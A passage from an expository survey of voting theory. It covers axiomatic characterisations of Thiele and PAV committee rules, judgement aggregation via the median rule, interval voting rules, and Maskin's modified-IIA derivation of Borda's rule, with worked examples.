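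Lackner and Skowron studied this case in *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (2021). They aimed to build a ranking of all committees from the winners and apply the earlier theorem to it. Chris Dong and Patrick Lederer point out in *Refined Characterizations of Approval-based Committee Scoring Rules* that the proof never shows that the constructed comparisons are free of cycles, and the gap seems surprisingly hard to close. The result also assumes a technical condition that even multi-winner approval voting violates.

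Dong and Lederer instead characterise two large subclasses. The first is the Thiele rules, which are the only rules for choosing winning committees that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity and *independence of losers*. The new axiom requires a winning committee to keep winning if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it.

Every Thiele rule meets this requirement because such a change leaves the committee's score unchanged and cannot raise any other committee's score. *Satisfaction approval voting*, which divides one point equally among the candidates on a ballot, violates it. Suppose there is one seat, two voters approve *b* and *c*, and one approves *a*. All three candidates tie with one point each. If the first two voters drop *c*, then *b* has two points and *a* loses, although *a*'s approvals are unchanged.

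As in the 2009 conjecture about rankings, the hard part of the proof is showing that the equations for the borders between outcomes fit together. When two committees differ in one member, neutrality and independence of losers determine the possible forms of the equation. When they differ in several members, one committee can be turned into the other by exchanging one member at a time. Dong and Lederer show that the equation between the two committees is a positive multiple of the sum of the equations for these single exchanges.

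Rules in the second subclass weight each ballot by a factor that depends on its length, then elect the candidates with the most weighted approvals. Satisfaction approval voting is one such rule. The extra axioms for this subclass are weak efficiency and *choice set convexity*. If *abc* and *ade* both win, for example, convexity requires *abd* to win too. Convexity suits an employer filling three unrelated jobs. PAV violates it by design. If one voter approves *a* and *b*, another approves *c* and *d*, and there are two seats, *ac* and *bd* win under PAV but *ab* does not.

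If $k \leq m-2$, only multi-winner approval voting and the rule that always declares a complete tie belong to both subclasses. PAV is the only Thiele rule that satisfies a very mild condition on party-list profiles. The condition is that if a committee includes all the candidates of one party, it must also include all the candidates of every party with more votes per candidate.

### Filling one seat at a time

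Finding a winning committee under PAV is NP-hard. *Sequential PAV* is much faster, since it starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the PAV score most. An example with two districts and two seats shows a drawback of this method.

| Approved candidates | *a* and *c* | *b* and *c* | *a* only | *b* only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| South | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
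| Together | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In the North, sequential PAV first elects *a*, who has six approvals. Five of *a*'s supporters also approve *c*, so electing *c* next would add only 2½ points, and *b* takes the second seat with 3. In the South, it elects *b* and then *a*. But in the combined electorate, *c* has ten approvals against nine each for *a* and *b*, so *c* takes the first seat and either *a* or *b* takes the second. Both districts elected *a* and *b*, so this violates reinforcement.

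PAV itself elects *a* and *b* in each district and in the union. But if the combined electorate had only one seat to fill, PAV would elect *c*, who would lose the seat if a second were added. PAV thus violates *committee monotonicity*, the requirement that a winning committee can always be extended to a larger winning committee by adding members. This hardly matters for a parliament but is awkward for a shortlist, since a candidate who makes a list of one should also make a list of two.

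Dong and Lederer (2023), in *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules*, found the form of reinforcement that sequential rules do satisfy, which applies to the choice of the next candidate. Suppose two electorates have both chosen the committee *W* so far, and some candidates could come next in both. If the combined electorate has also chosen *W*, then exactly those candidates can come next in the combined electorate. In the example, the North starts with *a* and the South with *b*, so the axiom does not apply to the first seat.

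They call the combination of this condition with committee monotonicity *consistent committee monotonicity*. Together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity and the requirement that every committee be able to win alone, it characterises the rules that fill each seat by adding up points. The points may depend on the length of the ballot, on how many approved candidates the voter already has, and on which seat is being filled. Two more axioms remove unwanted freedom:

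- Independence of losers removes the dependence on the length of the ballot.
- *Committee separability* stops the rule from changing its points from one seat to the next. If two groups of voters approve no candidate in common, it requires each winning committee to split into a part that wins in the first group and a part that wins in the second.

Only sequential Thiele rules are left, and one condition singles out sequential PAV among them. In elections where $n_1$ voters approve the same set of at least $k$ candidates and $n_2$ voters approve one other candidate, that candidate must get one of the $k$ seats if $n_2 > n_1/k$, and must not if $n_2 < n_1/k$.

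### Judgements on linked propositions

One can also describe a committee as a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each candidate, with exactly $k$ "yes" answers. In the more general setting of *judgement aggregation*, voters answer several yes-or-no questions, called issues, and logic or some other constraint allows only certain combinations of answers, called views.

The standard example is a court where a defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose seven judges vote as follows.

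| Judges | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5 to 2 | Yes, 5 to 2 | No, 4 to 3 |

The three majorities contradict each other, just as in a Condorcet cycle. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) discusses several ways to resolve this. The most prominent is the *median rule*, which adds up the votes for each answer in a view and selects the consistent view with the highest total. "Yes" to all three questions gets 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 votes. "No" to the third question and one of the first two gets 5 + 2 + 4 = 11, and "no" to all three gets 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. So the court finds the defendant liable, overruling only the narrowest majority.

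When the issues are comparisons between pairs of alternatives and the views are rankings, this is the Kemeny rule. When every voter names exactly $k$ candidates for a committee of $k$, it is multi-winner approval voting. The rule has many other names. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) lists "simple scoring rule" among them, though "scoring" here does not refer to points for places in a ranking.

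Neutrality does not carry over easily to judgements. Exchanging the first and third questions would turn the view "yes, no, no" into "no, no, yes", in which a defendant is liable without a contract. A renaming makes sense only if it keeps every consistent view consistent, and in the court the only such renaming exchanges the first two questions. Neutrality therefore does not determine how much weight the verdict should have relative to the reasons for it.

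The median rule counts all issues equally, which Nehring and Pivato consider natural in many cases but not all. A court, for example, may care most about the verdict. If a vote on liability counts more than three times as much as a vote on either of the other questions, the defendant is no longer liable, and the two views that each deny one premise tie. This weighted rule also satisfies reinforcement and continuity, because it still adds up points.

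Nehring and Pivato start from *supermajority efficiency* instead of neutrality. This is the idea that smaller majorities should give way to larger ones. In the court example, it is enough to determine the winning view. Listed from most to least, the votes for the answers in that view are 5, 5 and 3, while those for each view that denies one premise are 5, 4 and 2, so the winning view has at least as many votes at every position in the list. With rankings of four or more alternatives, however, a rule may have to weigh one large majority against two smaller ones.

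They then add the axiom of *decomposition*, which requires a rule to decide logically unrelated groups of issues separately. The two axioms characterise the *additive majority rules*, which use an increasing function to convert each margin into a "gain" and select the view with the highest total gain. The function may take infinitely large or small values, like Smith's infinitesimal points. The median rule is the case where the gain equals the margin. Slater's rule is near one extreme, where all majorities count nearly the same, and *ranked pairs* is near the other, where the largest majority outweighs any number of smaller ones.

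Among these rules, only the Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement, at least for rankings. This follows from Young and Levenglick's theorem, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the answer to only one issue, so every additive majority rule for rankings meets their Condorcet condition. The other rules violate reinforcement because margins add up when two electorates merge, but nonlinear functions of the margins do not.

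For other judgement problems, *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) compares ten rules, of which only three satisfy reinforcement. The median rule satisfies it for the same reason as the Kemeny rule. Nehring and Pivato give a general characterisation of the median rule in a companion paper.

### Intervals on a line

Neutrality also makes little sense when the alternatives have a natural order, such as possible times for a dinner. A rule may then treat the earliest time differently from one in the middle. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) studies rules that always select a single time when each voter reports an interval, such as "any time from six to eight".

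A *position-threshold rule* assigns each voter a position at each time $t$. The position is 1 if the voter's interval ends at $t$ or earlier, 0 if it begins after $t$, and otherwise a fixed weight $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. The rule selects the earliest time at which the average position reaches a threshold $\theta_t$. In the simplest case, all weights and thresholds are ½, so the positions of three voters must sum to at least 1½.

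| Interval | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 6 to 7 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 to 9 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 2½ | 3 |

The winner is seven o'clock, the only time that suits everyone. With weights of 1, the rule takes the median of the voters' earliest times and selects six. With weights of 0, it uses their latest times and selects eight. Weights of ½ give the *endpoint-median rule*, which replaces each voter with two half-voters, one at each end of the voter's interval. Lederer proves that this is the only position-threshold rule that always selects a time acceptable to everyone if there is one, and selects a time whenever more than half of the voters report it as their only option.

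Reinforcement here means that if two groups select the same time, the combined group selects it too. Position-threshold rules satisfy this because positions and thresholds both add when groups are combined. But the endpoint-median rule violates continuity, which for a rule with a single winner requires $f(nR + R') = f(R)$ for all large enough $n$. If one voter wants six o'clock and another wants nine, the rule selects six. However many copies of this pair there are, adding one more voter for nine makes nine the winner.

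When a rule can return ties, Myerson's continuity allows the extra voter to break the tie between six and nine. A rule with a single winner has already chosen one of the two, and one voter can reverse that choice. This reversal can occur whenever a group can reach a threshold exactly. If voters report single times, an irrational threshold such as $1/\sqrt2$ prevents it, because no share of the voters can equal the threshold, but requiring an irrational threshold excludes the ordinary median.

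Lederer's *right-biased continuity* keeps as much of the axiom as the tie-break allows. It distinguishes two cases:

- If $R'$ selects the same time as $R$ or an earlier one, enough copies of $R$ must restore the winner of $R$.
- If $R'$ selects a later time, the winner may move later, but with enough copies of $R$ it must be no later than some time that a voter in $R$ reported.

In the example, the extra voter can move the winner from six to nine because one of the original pair had asked for nine. The axiom thus protects large groups and fixes the direction of the tie-break. Without it, a rule could instead select the earliest time at which the average position *exceeds* the threshold.

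Lederer proves that only position-threshold rules satisfy anonymity, reinforcement, right-biased continuity, *unanimity* and *robustness*. Unanimity requires a time to win if it is the only one in every voter's interval. Robustness requires that when a voter removes the earliest time from their interval, the winner stays the same, unless it was the removed time, in which case it may move to the next one. Similarly, if a voter removes the latest time and that time was the winner, the winner may move to the one before it; otherwise it must stay the same. If voters like times less the further they are from their interval, robustness ensures that nobody gains by reporting a false interval.

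The weights and thresholds must also ensure that once one time reaches its threshold, every later time does too. The proof begins with voters whose intervals each contain a single time, and takes the thresholds from a 1980 theorem of Moulin's. It then uses Young's method of separating convex cones by hyperplanes to extend the rule to longer intervals and obtain the weights.

Because the theorem does not assume neutrality, different times can have different thresholds. If the threshold is ¾ for six o'clock and ¼ for seven, and half the voters want six and half want nine, the rule selects seven, although no voter wants it. Seven might be a reasonable compromise for a dinner, but if the alternatives were candidates ordered from left to right, it would be hard to explain to voters why a candidate with no supporters had won. Lederer shows that if the winner must always be in some voter's interval,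 all thresholds that matter must be equal.

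## Weakening Arrow's independence axiom: Maskin's route to Borda, 2020 to 2025

Young's 1974 theorem derives Borda's rule from reinforcement. Maskin starts instead from Arrow's conditions and weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives just enough to let a ballot show how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to another.

### What IIA discards

Maskin thinks IIA has a good purpose, which is to prevent vote splitting. The 2016 Republican primaries inspired this example:

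| | 40% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Trump | Rubio | Kasich |
| Second | Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Third | Rubio | Trump | Rubio |

Trump wins under plurality, although 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Kasich to first place, Kasich would win, even though nobody's preference between Trump and Kasich would have changed. IIA therefore excludes plurality.

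But IIA also excludes Borda's rule, for a different reason. Suppose there are 100 voters, and 45 of them move *c* up one place.

| 45 voters | 55 voters | Points for *a* | Points for *b* | Points for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | *bac* | 145 | 155 | 0 |
| *acb* | *bac* | 145 | 110 | 45 |

The change puts *a* ahead of *b*, though no voter has changed how they rank *a* against *b*. Nobody ranks *c* first, so *c* is not splitting anyone's vote. Maskin takes the new ballots as evidence that the 45 voters prefer *a* to *b* more strongly than their old ballots suggested. A supporter of majority rule will object that 55 of the 100 voters still rank *b* first.

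If an observer cannot tell the alternatives apart in advance, the expected difference between a voter's utilities for *a* and *b* is twice as large when *c* ranks between them as when it does not. The voter's three utility levels are equally likely to belong to the alternatives in any order. When *c* is between *a* and *b*, the difference is the whole range from the highest level to the lowest. Otherwise, *c* is equally likely to be above or below both, so the difference is equally likely to be either of the two gaps between neighbouring levels. These gaps add up to the whole range, so their average is half of it.

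### Modified IIA

*Modified IIA* requires the collective ranking of *x* and *y* to be the same in two profiles if each voter ranks *x* and *y* in the same order in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. Maskin had published a similar condition in 2020.

In the example with 100 voters, the number of alternatives between *a* and *b* changes on 45 ballots, so the axiom allows the result to change. In the primary example, Rubio's supporters always rank Kasich directly above Trump, so the axiom still excludes plurality. It also excludes instant runoff. If Rubio has 35% and Kasich 25%, Kasich is eliminated and Trump beats Rubio, but Kasich wins outright once Rubio's supporters rank Kasich first.

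Borda's rule satisfies modified IIA because a voter who ranks *x* $k$ places above *y* adds $k$ points to the lead of *x* over *y*. The axiom also allows other weightings, such as counting a two-place gap four times as much as a one-place gap, but the totals could then form a cycle, as they do in Lederer's family of rules.

### The theorem

Maskin's published theorem, from 2025, states that a continuous social welfare function satisfies the following six axioms if and only if it is Borda's rule:

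- *Unrestricted domain.*
- *Modified IIA.*
- *Anonymity.*
- *Neutrality.*
- *Positive responsiveness:* if *x* rises relative to *y* on some ballots, it does not fall relative to *y* in the collective ranking. If the two were tied and a positive share of voters switched from *y* to *x*, then *x* is now ahead.
- *Ranking consistency:* if several separate groups have the same collective ranking, without ties, its top alternative is also the sole top alternative for all the groups together.

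The electorate is a continuum, so a profile records shares of voters. The rule must give a ranking for every group with a positive share. Continuity is defined as in the section on utilities, by a condition on convergent sequences of profiles.

Ranking consistency is a much weaker form of reinforcement. Instant runoff satisfies it, even though in the first section's example *a* won both the North and the South but lost their union. The axiom does not apply to that example because the North's full ranking was *acb* and the South's was *abc*.

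### The argument for three alternatives

*Step 1. A balanced cycle produces a tie.* Suppose a third of the voters report *abc*, a third *bca* and a third *cab*. The three alternatives are in identical positions, so by anonymity and neutrality they tie.

*Step 2. Two small preferences balance one large one.* In this profile, two thirds of the voters put *a* directly above *b*, and the rest put *b* two places above *a*. By modified IIA, *a* and *b* tie in every profile with these same gaps. One example is the nine voters from the section on the Kemeny rule, six of whom put *a* directly above *b* and three of whom put *b* two places above *a*. None of the axioms specifies how to weigh one voter's preference against another's, but as Maskin points out, the two-to-one ratio follows from the axioms in combination.

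If voters may report only the three rankings in the cycle, positive responsiveness completes the proof: the social ranking must place *a* above *b* exactly when more than two thirds of the voters do, as it does under Borda's rule. On this restricted domain, a voter's order of *a* and *b* determines the gap between them, so modified IIA is equivalent to IIA, and Borda's rule satisfies Arrow's full independence condition.

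*Step 3. Every Borda tie is a mixture of simple ties.* The opposite cycle also produces a tie, and so do equal numbers of voters with opposite gaps of the same size. Any profile at which *a* and *b* have equal Borda scores is a mixture of these ties, apart from moves of *c* that leave the gaps unchanged. For example, suppose three voters report *acb*, five *bca*, two *abc* and two *cab*. They form three opposing pairs, each with one *acb* and one *bca*, and two copies of the cycle.

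*Step 4. The mixture is also a tie.* Reinforcement would imply this directly, but ranking consistency applies only to groups with the same strict ranking. Maskin therefore changes a few ballots in each part so that every part has the ranking *abc*. Ranking consistency then puts *a* first in the whole electorate. Similar changes in the other direction put *b* first. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that *a* and *b* tie.

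*Step 5. The rule agrees with Borda's everywhere else.* Suppose *a* has the higher Borda score at some profile but the rule does not put *a* above *b*. We gradually switch voters from *a* to *b* until the Borda scores are equal. By positive responsiveness, the rule then puts *b* strictly above *a*, which contradicts step 4.

### Three alternatives or more

In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) shows that ranking consistency is necessary with three alternatives by giving a non-Borda rule that satisfies all the other axioms. The rule separates voters who rank the alternatives *abc*, *bca* or *cab* from those who rank them *acb*, *bac* or *cba*. It calculates Borda scores within each camp, multiplies them by 2 plus the camp's share of the electorate, and adds the results. Voters in the larger camp therefore count for slightly more.

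The first electorate below uses the numbers from Gendler's example of a disagreement with Borda's rule. Adding a second electorate shows how the rule violates ranking consistency.

| Electorate | Lead of *a* over *b* in the first camp | Lead in the second camp | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 *abc*, 8 *bca*, 4 *bac* | 3 (27 voters) | −4 (4 voters) | *abc* |
| 2 *bca*, 6 *acb*, 9 *bac* | −4 (2 voters) | 3 (15 voters) | *abc* |
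| Together | −1 (29 voters) | −1 (19 voters) | *bac* |

In each electorate *a* wins because the larger camp favours it, but in the union both camps favour *b*.

The case for continuity is less clear. Maskin's example of a rule meant to violate only continuity differs from Borda's rule only at the twelve-voter profile in step 3 and its renamings. But this rule also violates modified IIA. All three alternatives have equal Borda scores at that profile, and *b* compares with *c* exactly as *c* does with *a*, so a rule that breaks the tie must rank one of *b* and *c* above the other. Seven voters put *b* directly above *c*, three put *c* directly above *b*, and two put *c* two places above *b*. The same gaps separate *a* and *b* when four voters report *abc*, three *cab*, two *cba*, two *bca* and one *bac*. The rule follows Borda's there and declares a tie, so it treats the same gaps differently.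 It remains unclear whether continuity is needed with three alternatives.

*Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* proves that, with four or more alternatives and any finite number of voters, the only rules satisfying unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality are Borda's rule, its reverse and the rule that always declares a complete tie. Adding the Pareto principle leaves only Borda's rule. The result requires neither continuity nor ranking consistency, and it answers a question that Maskin had left open.

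Gendler's three-alternative rule depends on inferring a voter's camp from the gap between *a* and *b*. For example, a voter who puts *a* two places above *b* must have the ranking *acb*. With a fourth alternative *d*, the one between them could be *c* or *d*, so the voter could belong to either camp.

The proof for four or more alternatives combines comparisons within a single electorate instead of merging electorates. If *a* ties with *b* and *b* ties with *c*, then *a* ties with *c*, and each voter's gap from *a* to *c* is the sum of the gaps from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. Extra places on the ballot allow many more such combinations, enough to show that every Borda tie is a tie under the rule.

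An infinite electorate requires one more assumption, and either positive responsiveness or the Pareto principle is enough. Without it, the axiom of choice allows a rule under which an alternative wins with an average lead of 1 place but loses with an average lead of $\sqrt2$ places.

### Comparing the two routes

Young and Maskin both assume neutrality. Young's other axioms are reinforcement, cancellation and faithfulness, and they imply anonymity, which Maskin assumes.

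Someone who cares only about a court of nine judges has little reason to accept reinforcement, but can accept the theorem for finite electorates if there are at least four alternatives. A supporter of plurality accepts reinforcement but rejects both cancellation and modified IIA. A supporter of Condorcet's principle can accept cancellation and ranking consistency, both of which the Kemeny rule satisfies, but must reject modified IIA and reinforcement for winners.

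People who doubt that ballots reveal how strongly voters feel can still accept Young's derivation, because cancellation makes the outcome depend only on majority margins, to which every voter contributes equally. The two derivations lead to the same rule because the gap in rank between two alternatives on a ballot equals the difference between the numbers of alternatives they beat on it.

### Other derivations for a fixed electorate

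Several other theorems derive Borda's rule for a fixed number of voters, using axioms about changes that offset each other. *Characterizing the Borda ranking rule for a fixed population* (Mihara 2017) uses positive responsiveness, a weak form of neutrality, and a cancellation axiom, under which the collective ranking of *x* and *y* stays the same if changes in their relative positions on different ballots cancel out.

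Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, use a similar condition to single out Borda's rule among scoring rules. If one voter ranks *x* directly above *y* and another ranks *y* directly above *x*, *balancedness* requires the winners to stay the same when both voters swap the two. Plurality violates this when the ballots *abc* and *cba* become *bac* and *cab*, because the winners change from *a* and *c* to *b* and *c*.

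Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black’s Voting Rule*, begin with profiles where all voters who put something between *x* and *y* agree on which of the two is better. Their axiom of *quasi-majoritarianism* ranks *x* and *y* by points. Each gets one point for every voter who prefers it to the other, and one more for every alternative that such a voter puts between them. In the second row of the earlier table, *a* gets 45 + 45 = 90 points against 55 for *b*. A further axiom extends the comparison to all profiles. They then adapt the approach to Black's rule, which they believe nobody had characterised before.

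Quasi-majoritarianism assumes Borda's weighting of the gaps between alternatives in voters' rankings for the profiles it covers, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that weighting. Maskin's theorem is more informative here because modified IIA allows a rule to use these gaps without specifying how much weight they get.

### Are gaps good evidence?

Maskin's argument from expected utilities supports taking account of gaps in rank, but not always with Borda's weights. Suppose there are four alternatives, and every voter considers two of them good and two bad, with little difference within each pair. A gap of two or three places always separates a good alternative from a bad one, while a gap of one place does so only one time in three. The expected differences in utility for gaps of one, two and three places are then in the ratio 1 : 3 : 3, but Borda's rule weights them 1 : 2 : 3. The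 axioms require Borda's weights, whatever the voters' actual utilities, to keep the collective ranking free of cycles.

Once the candidates are known, the assumption that the observer is ignorant is also questionable. Maskin replies that a society often adopts a voting rule long before it knows which alternatives it will face, when it has no reason to expect large differences between particular pairs of alternatives.

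One could instead ask voters how strongly they feel, as range voting does. Maskin objects that no experiment can verify the answers. Choices between lotteries reveal attitudes to risk, which may differ from strength of preference. Voters also have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two alternatives. If they rank the two instead, they can do no better than report their true preference.

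### Added clones

Maskin's claim that modified IIA prevents spoilers depends on a particular definition of a spoiler. Under this definition, candidate *c* spoils the election for *b* if *b* beats *a* when everyone ranks *c* last, but *a* beats *b* when some voters move *c* to the top. Such a move never puts *c* between *a* and *b*, so modified IIA prevents it from changing their order.

The definition does not cover a candidate who *helps* an ally. As the section on lotteries showed, *b*'s party can win by nominating a second candidate whom everyone ranks just below *b*. Modified IIA permits this because the new candidate widens the gap between *a* and *b* on the ballots of *b*'s supporters but not on the ballots of *a*'s supporters. With ten such candidates, a 10% minority could put *b* ahead of *a*.

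Here the party itself produced the evidence of strong feelings that a defender of Borda's rule might see in the extra candidates. Maskin's point about adopting the rule in advance does not help, because parties choose their candidates after they know the rule. The objection matters less when nobody controls the list of alternatives, or when both sides can add to it equally easily.

### Strategic ranking

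Voters can create the same evidence by misreporting their rankings. According to Electowiki's *Borda count*, a voter most influences a contest between two front-runners by ranking the preferred one first and the other last. In the example with 100 voters, if the 45 who prefer *a* sincerely rank *b* second, they can make *a* win by reporting *acb* instead of *abc*.

If both sides do this, a candidate whom almost nobody wants can win. Suppose 48 voters report *acb*, 49 report *bca* and three report *cab*. Then *c* wins with 103 points, against 99 for *a* and 98 for *b*, although only three voters rank *c* first.

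Maskin replies that every reasonable rule based on rankings sometimes rewards a false ballot, and that rules based on reported utilities are more vulnerable to such ballots. This is a fair answer to supporters of range voting but a weaker one to supporters of plurality, because moving a rival from second place to last has no effect under plurality.
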